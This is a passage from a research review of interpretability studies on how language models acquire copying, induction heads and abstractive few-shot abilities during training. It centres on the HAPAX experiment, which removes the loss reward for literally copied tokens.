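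Long gaps are therefore much more reliable than short ones when there is only one run. The long gap between induction heads and FV heads in the Pythia models, for instance, appeared at every size. The much shorter gap between near-perfect repetition and the first correct translations in Körner and colleagues' model is less certain, and in another run it might be several times as long or almost absent.

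Variation between seeds could also help explain a lag. If translation depends on the heads that copy, runs in which those heads form late should also translate late. If translation has its own mechanism, the two onsets should vary more independently, after accounting for each run's general speed. The existing runs are not well suited to this test because the largest models have 410 million parameters, and Liu and colleagues left out all models smaller than that because they performed so poorly on the tasks.

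Some interventions change the lag for one ability but not for another. When Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on artificial symbols before English, the models learned to repeat a word sooner, even counting the training on symbols. They did not consistently learn to complete a numbered list sooner. This result is preliminary because it comes from only four seeds, but it suggests that the architecture alone does not determine how far apart in training two abilities appear.

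### Copying that improves after the usual measure levels off

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, that the ability to copy does not appear all at once. They trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, using three random seeds. In their test, the model saw 50 sequences of random tokens, each about 18 tokens long, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and had to supply the remaining six.

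The token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats after about 1.85 billion tokens, so in-context learning was complete by Olsson and colleagues' measure. But accuracy on the copying test stayed low until 10 billion tokens and rose sharply at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network suddenly does well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data.

A simpler explanation is that their test is strict, because the model has to find one sequence among 50 and then get six tokens in a row right. If it gets each token right with probability 0.70, independently of the others, it completes $0.70^6$, or 12%, of the sequences. At 0.95, it completes 74%. A moderate improvement in copying single tokens could therefore look like a surge. The induction heads were also still changing. In one model the researchers examined, they formed first in the shallower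 layers and later in the deeper ones, so they did not all finish forming at the same point in training.

The surge depended more on the number of updates than on the amount of text. Models with three different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although one had by then been trained on four times as many tokens as another. Lv and colleagues cite research suggesting that large batches help a model acquire knowledge but hold back its in-context abilities. If that is right, a larger batch would delay copying more than vocabulary learning, and the lag between copying and translation would shrink for a reason that has little to do with either mechanism.

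### Test formats that hide an ability

The format of a test matters most for weak models. Hu and Frank compared easier and harder formats in 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the digit puzzles, the model chose among given answers in the easier format and wrote its own in the harder one. For two other tests, predicting the last word of a passage and recognising grammatical sentences, the easier format read the model's probabilities directly, and the harder one asked it a question, such as which word was most likely to come next. In all three tests, the harder format lowered small models' scores more than large models' scores. A fourth test, with questions whose intuitive answer is wrong, showed no clear effect of size.

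In the Pythia models, unlike the others, having to write an answer lowered performance by about the same amount at every size, perhaps because they had trained on much less text.

Training had a similar effect to size. In OLMo 7B, the probability of the right last word soon reached a high plateau when Hu and Frank measured it directly, but it rose for much longer when they asked for the word in a question. Using only the question would date the ability too late. OLMo-2-7B ranked a missing combination first long before it wrote it, so dating that ability only by what the model writes raises the same problem.

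Differences in format probably explain part of the order that Liu and colleagues found. Many of the tasks learned late use long instructions or lettered answers, while copying needs neither. Translation is more comparable with copying because both require a short answer that must match exactly. However, exact matching may penalize translation more, since "salut" is a reasonable French translation of "hello" but is marked wrong if the expected answer is "bonjour". When Körner and colleagues tested repetition and translation with the same kind of prompt, translation still appeared later than repetition.

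## Training a model with the reward for copying removed

The order in which abilities appear can't show whether a later ability needs an earlier one. To test whether abstractive abilities depend on the early rise of induction heads, Şahin and colleagues trained a language model without the reward for literal copying. If they do, they should develop late or not at all in this model.

*In-Context Learning Without Copying* calls the method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The first version of the paper appeared under that title in November 2025, and a revised version followed in October 2026.

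### Which tokens count in training

Ordinary training computes a loss for every token. HAPAX leaves out any token that completes a pair of neighbouring tokens already present earlier in the same training text. If $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, the set of omitted positions is

$$M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}$$

and the model minimises its average loss over $U$, the set of remaining positions:

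$$L=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The omitted tokens stay in the text, so the model can still attend to them. It just gets no credit for predicting them. In this sentence, with each word treated as one token, bold marks the omitted ones:

the red fox saw the **red** hen and the **red** **fox** ran

| Token | Pair it completes | Has the pair occurred before? | Does the token count? |
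|---|---|---|---|
| Second "the" | saw the | No | Yes |
| Second "red" | the red | Yes | No |
| "hen" | red hen | No | Yes |
| Third "red" | the red | Yes | No |
| Second "fox" | red fox | Yes | No |
| "ran" | fox ran | No | Yes |

The second "the" still counts because an induction head can predict the continuation of a repeated sequence but not its first token.

This rule removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. After the second "red", an induction head would predict "fox", but the token counted in the loss is "hen". After the second "fox", it would predict "saw", but the counted token is "ran". The same is true throughout the training data, because a counted token never forms a pair that has occurred before. Literal induction is therefore wrong at every position counted in the loss, and the model can do better by making the earlier continuation less likely.

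Şahin and colleagues trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, using Pythia's architecture and settings. Both started from the same initial weights and trained for 19,900 steps, or 41.7 billion tokens. For the HAPAX model, 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) did not count toward the loss.

A model might still learn to copy from near-repetitions. For example, "National" with and without a space before it are different tokens, but the standard model represents them by very similar vectors. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant that also omits a token if its pair only resembles an earlier one. Two tokens count as similar if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, exceeds 0.3. This low cut-off removes 52.5% of positions, including many that have little to do with copying, so the researchers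 treat the variant as a stress test.

The change to the loss followed an attempt to suppress the heads directly. Penalising attention to the token that should come next lowered the prefix-matching scores, but the model still copied random sequences. Its heads had learned to attend one position later, where a previous-token head had probably recorded the token to be copied.

In another attempt, on a 160-million-parameter model, they reset the weights of any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3. The model then formed about three times as many high-scoring heads as it would have without the resets. It kept learning to copy as long as the training data rewarded copying. The late penalty that Yang and colleagues applied to copying heads in SmolLM2-360M had the same weakness, since it left the reward in place.

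### The effect on copying

The HAPAX model lost most of its ability to repeat random sequences. Because it also learned from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a control model in which they omitted the same number of positions from each text but chose them at random. These are the results at step 5,000:

| Model | Copying accuracy (%) | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7 | 2.67 |
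| Random positions omitted | 93.5 | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3 | 3.76 |

Removing nearly a third of the training signal at random hardly affected copying, so the choice of which tokens to omit mattered more than the amount omitted. The control run stopped at step 5,000, so we don't know how a model trained this way would have done on few-shot tasks at the end of training.

The HAPAX model's copying accuracy later recovered somewhat, from about 14% of the standard model's at step 5,000 to about 34% by the end, although training had never rewarded literal copying. The stricter variant ended at about 11%.

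The HAPAX model also did worse on extractive tasks. When the task was to give the first of three words, the standard model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%, which is worse than picking one of the three at random. One likely reason is that many words consist of several tokens. To write "waxwing" a second time, a model has to repeat two token pairs, "w" followed by "ax" and "ax" followed by "wing", and HAPAX training discourages repeating any pair.

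### Results on 34 abstractive tasks

The main test consisted of 34 abstractive tasks, with five solved examples in each prompt. Eight tasks involve manipulating letters, such as capitalising a word. Four concern word forms or meanings, such as plurals and antonyms, and 11 require factual knowledge. Another eight require translating a word into English. In the remaining three, which are sentence-level tasks, the model classifies news stories, judges the sentiment of reviews or answers multiple-choice questions.

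Şahin and colleagues ran every task in two ways. In the ordinary version, the right answer could appear among the solved examples. In the other version, they excluded examples with the same answer as the query. These are the average accuracies at the end of training, in per cent:

| Tasks | Ordinary: standard model | Ordinary: HAPAX | Answer excluded: standard model | Answer excluded: HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
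| Letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

In the ordinary version, the HAPAX model was about as accurate overall as the standard one, and it did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Its slightly lower average is due entirely to the three sentence-level tasks. Without them, it would average 20.4%, compared with 18.8% for the standard model.

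In the second version, the examples exclude the right answer, so a model cannot score by copying it. One task asks which instrument a musician plays and has only four possible answers. If all four were equally common, the right one would appear among five random examples 76% of the time. The standard model scored 23.9% on this task in the ordinary version but 0.0% in the second, so its correct answers were probably just copied. With the answer excluded, the HAPAX model did better than the standard model on 26 of the 28 tasks where their scores differed significantly.

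But excluding the answer also gives the HAPAX model an advantage. If a review is favourable and the only labels are "positive" and "negative", all five examples must be labelled "negative". A model that tends to copy will answer "negative", while one that has learned not to repeat a pair may answer "positive" regardless of the review's content. This could explain part of the result on sentiment, where the HAPAX model scored 36.8% and the standard model 2.7%. In the ordinary version, the same tendency not to repeat counts against the HAPAX model, which scored 17.4% on sentiment compared with the standard model's 64.6%. Neither version cleanly measures how well the two models classify sentences.

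Translation is a better test because it has so many possible answers that the right one rarely appears among the examples. Excluding the cases where it does appear made no difference to either model's results. The HAPAX model did slightly better overall and significantly better in four of the eight languages, with no significant difference in the other four. The exclusion also made no difference to the results for word forms and meanings, where the HAPAX model led by more than nine percentage points.

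The stricter variant averaged only 10.9% in the ordinary version and 12.8% with the answer excluded, but it was the best of the three models at translation, with 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that the similarity rule omits many tokens whose pairs resemble earlier ones in the same language, but few that match across languages. The remaining training signal would then favour translation. If so, the gain came from the change in training signal and isn't evidence that copying had been holding translation back.

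Larger models gave similar results. Şahin and colleagues trained a standard model and a HAPAX model, each with 2.8 billion parameters, on 52.4 billion tokens. In the ordinary version, the HAPAX model averaged 25.2% and the standard model 23.0%. When the answer was excluded, the HAPAX model averaged 30.3% and the standard model 18.4%. The HAPAX model translated 13.3% of words correctly, and the standard model translated 9.6%.

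### When the abilities appeared

The two models acquired abstractive abilities at similar times. Şahin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps (about 210 million tokens), often enough to separate the onset of copying from later changes. They also trained both models with two more random seeds. In these runs, average accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% in both models until step 3,000, then rose in both together.

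In the standard models with these seeds, the token-loss difference peaked at step 1,600. Abstractive accuracy therefore began to rise at least 1,400 steps, or about 3 billion tokens, after the transition that Olsson and colleagues attributed to induction heads. The HAPAX models never went through that transition, but their abstractive accuracy rose on the same schedule, so the time since the transition did not determine that schedule. The accuracies are averages over 34 tasks, however, so an earlier start in some tasks could hide a delay in others.

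The HAPAX models made early gains on abstractive tasks with few strong induction heads. This also bears on Yin and Steinhardt's suggestion that induction heads produced the early few-shot gains in the Pythia models. In standard models, copied answers may account for part of the initial rise, but the abstractive part may need another explanation.

### FV heads, concept heads and previous-token heads

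FV heads and concept induction heads both formed in the HAPAX model. The concept copying scores of its heads, ranked from highest to lowest, followed much the same curve as in the standard model. Removing the FV heads hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. FV heads formed even though very few heads ever became strong induction heads, which is evidence against a strong form of the conjecture that FV heads grow out of induction heads.

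The HAPAX model had fewer and weaker induction heads. In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, with scores that rose suddenly early in training and then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps. With two other seeds, the standard models had 8 and 9 such heads, and the HAPAX models had 1 and 2.

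Even heads that attended to the token after the current token's previous occurrence often did not copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model, six made that token less likely, compared with two of ten in the standard model. Training would reward this suppression, because under HAPAX that token is never the correct answer at positions that count toward the loss.

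The largest difference came from removing previous-token heads. In the standard model, removing the two strongest reduced few-shot accuracy almost to zero. Removing them did less damage in the HAPAX model and less still in the stricter variant. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the standard model relies on a tightly coupled circuit, while HAPAX leads to strategies spread over more components. The damage may not be specific to few-shot tasks, because previous-token heads also help a model assemble words from several tokens. But the result suggests that the two models do these tasks somewhat differently.

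### The token-loss difference without copied tokens

The HAPAX model hardly learned to use context, by Olsson and colleagues' measure. Its token-loss difference stayed near zero early in training and then became negative, meaning it predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. The difference levelled off at about 0.42 nats in the standard models with the two further seeds.

Later positions contain more tokens that a model could predict by copying, because more text has come before them. That alone can produce this contrast, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that copying could predict 20% of tokens at position 50 and 35% at position 500:

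| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that copying can't predict, either model | 3.60 | 3.40 | 0.20 |
| Tokens that copying can predict, standard model | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
| Tokens that copying can predict, HAPAX model | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| All tokens, standard model | 3.16 | 2.70 | 0.46 |
| All tokens, HAPAX model | 3.88 | 3.96 | −0.08 |

In this example, the two models make equally good use of context on tokens they can't copy. The overall differences are unequal only because one model is good at the tokens that become more common later in the text and the other is bad at them.

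Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts, the sudden jump disappeared and both models improved gradually. The revised paper reports no significant difference between them, although the first version had described the HAPAX model as slightly ahead. The HAPAX model also had a lower loss at both positions, as expected, because it had trained only on tokens of this kind.

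The jump was the main link between induction heads and in-context learning in general. If it disappears once copied tokens are excluded, we can learn from its timing when a model learns to copy, but very little about when it learns to translate.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that a model can acquire these abstractive abilities without an abrupt rise of induction heads, at about the same time and to about the same level as a model that has one.

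Induction may still play a part in few-shot tasks. At least one strong prefix-matching head remained in every HAPAX run, and copying was weakened but not eliminated. Singh and colleagues' small transformer needed only one working induction head to do its task. A single head might also be enough for the induction that few-shot tasks require, but no experiment on the HAPAX model isolates that head's role.

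HAPAX also leaves the reward for other forms of induction largely intact. If a text contains "My dog sleeps. Mon chien dort", the pair "chien dort" is new, so "dort" counts toward the training loss. Training therefore still fully rewards a head that matches "chien" with "dog" and helps predict "dort" from "sleeps". Even the stricter variant rarely treats words from different languages as similar. The experiment therefore tests whether literal copying has to come first, but leaves open Olsson and colleagues' idea that a more abstract kind of induction performs translation.

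Previous-token heads, which are half of the literal circuit, also formed in the HAPAX model, and the abstractive tasks may depend on the information they provide. If copying and translation share any component, it could be these heads. To test that, researchers would have to keep the heads from forming, which would probably damage the model in many other ways.

The result also doesn't show how a standard model learns to translate. Removing previous-token heads affected the HAPAX model and the standard model differently, which suggests that the HAPAX model learned in a partly different way. Induction heads may therefore still help a standard model learn these tasks.

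The scores are also low. The 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model translated 11.9% of French words, 11.7% of Spanish words and 0.6% of Indonesian words. The word lists include pairs such as "adresse" and "address", which a model could get right largely from their spelling. Accuracy on most of the 34 tasks rose when the prompt contained five examples instead of one, so the models made some use of the examples. But the models were at an early stage of learning to translate, and the results may not apply to the skill larger models eventually reach. Training also stopped at step 19,900, not long after step 16,000, when FV scores began to rise in the Pythia models.

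Finally, the evidence comes from only four pairs of models: a main pair with 1 billion parameters per model, two further pairs, and one pair of larger models. The two further pairs used different hardware and numerical precision and ran for only 18,000 steps. The results were in the same direction in all four pairs, so the survival of abstractive abilities is unlikely to be an accident, but four pairs are too few to measure a small difference in onset.

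### Prefix matching in an untrained model

Some heads in the HAPAX model match prefixes, which is puzzling because training didn't reward copying. Şahin and colleagues suspected that some heads tend to match prefixes from the start and need only previous-token information. They tested this by moving that information into an untrained model.

They ran the standard model's checkpoint from step 5,000 on repeated random tokens and recorded the output of layer 4. This was the earliest layer with a strong previous-token head, and neither it nor any earlier layer contained a strong prefix-matching head. They then ran the model with its initial random weights, replacing the output of layer 4 with the recorded one. Although the later layers were untrained, the highest prefix-matching score among their heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

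A simplified calculation shows how a random head could do this. Suppose that the previous-token head writes the vector $x$ of each token into the next position. The score with which a later head matches the current token to its earlier occurrence is then

$$s = x^{\top}Wx$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. If token vectors point in random directions, the average of $s$ over many tokens is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of $W$. For two different tokens, the average score is zero. In a random matrix the diagonal sum is positive about half the time, so some heads slightly favour matching tokens by luck. Training can then strengthen the tendency.

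The three heads that scored highest after the transplant were also among the five strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of the standard model's training. This overlap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Two of the top three prefix-matching heads in the HAPAX model also responded to the transplant. Since both models began with the same weights, Şahin and colleagues conclude that some of the prefix matching left in the HAPAX model may reflect a tendency already present in those weights.

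Fittschen and colleagues found no such persistence. They trained a model three times from the same initial weights in its inner layers, but with different word vectors, tokenizers and data orderings. No induction head appeared in the same place in any two runs, and the prefix-matching scores of the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated between runs (0.01). If initial weights favour certain heads, other differences can apparently override that effect. The standard and HAPAX models may have ended up with some of the same heads because they had more in common than these runs did, including their initial word vectors.

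The reward for suppression may also explain why heads develop prefix matching. To make an earlier continuation less likely, a head must first find it by prefix matching. An initial tendency could influence which heads develop this ability, while training rewards its development.

### Changing the timing in both directions

HAPAX only weakens induction. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used a related method both to speed up the formation of induction heads and to prevent it. Their model had 3 million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no multilayer perceptrons.

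HAPAX chooses tokens by looking at the text. Wang and Murfet chose them by their estimated effect on the heads. For every token and every head, they estimated how strongly the head would respond to a small change in that token's weight in the training data, a quantity they call susceptibility. They then looked for the main patterns of variation in these estimates. One pattern separated tokens that continue a repeated sequence from other tokens. It gave each token a score $c$, which was strongly negative for repeated sequences, and they multiplied the token's loss by

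$$w(c)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } c\le -2\\[2pt] 1-\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)\,c & \text{if } -2<c<0\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } c\ge 0\end{cases}$$

With $a=4$, a clear case of repetition counts four times as much as usual, and a borderline one with $c=-1$ counts 2.5 times as much. With $a=0$, clear cases don't count at all, as in HAPAX. They trained four models with each setting:

| Weight of repeated sequences ($a$) | Effect on induction heads |
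|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form |
| 1 | One, sometimes two |
| 2 | Form earlier and reach higher scores |
| 4 | Form earlier and reach higher scores, often three |

The timing of induction heads therefore depends on how much repetition the training rewards, and researchers can make them appear earlier or later. Chen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by duplicating or masking whole texts.

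Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern in this small model but remained in the HAPAX model. A two-layer model may use previous-token information for little besides induction, whereas a larger model also needs it to put words together. In the small model, removing the reward for repetition therefore comes closer to removing the entire circuit.

Setting $a=0$ had the side effect of changing the heads' responses to parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Estimating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. Wang and Murfet did not test any few-shot tasks, and a model this small could probably do few of them. Their results show that induction heads can form earlier, but not whether other abilities would then appear earlier too.

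Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, studied a similar question in models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. They inserted short exercises into the training text, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens in the same order or reversed. Some models got only one kind of exercise, and others got an even mix. At the start of training, an exercise preceded about half of the texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models of the same size received the same number of updates, with or without exercises.

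The exercises made the induction heads more active but didn't consistently improve few-shot performance. Of the 1-billion-parameter models trained with exercises, the one given the even mix did best on 14 standard tests, averaging 24.3%. The model trained only on natural text averaged 24.2%. On 19 simpler tasks of the kind Todd and colleagues used, the model trained only on natural text did best.

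Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This did the most damage to the models trained only on natural text, even though their induction heads were less active. So a head can become better at induction without the model's few-shot performance depending on it more. Sabry and Belz measured the heads at the end of training, so their results don't rule out that the exercises brought some abilities forward temporarily. The exercises rewarded only literal copying of random tokens, which would do little to teach a head to match words by meaning.
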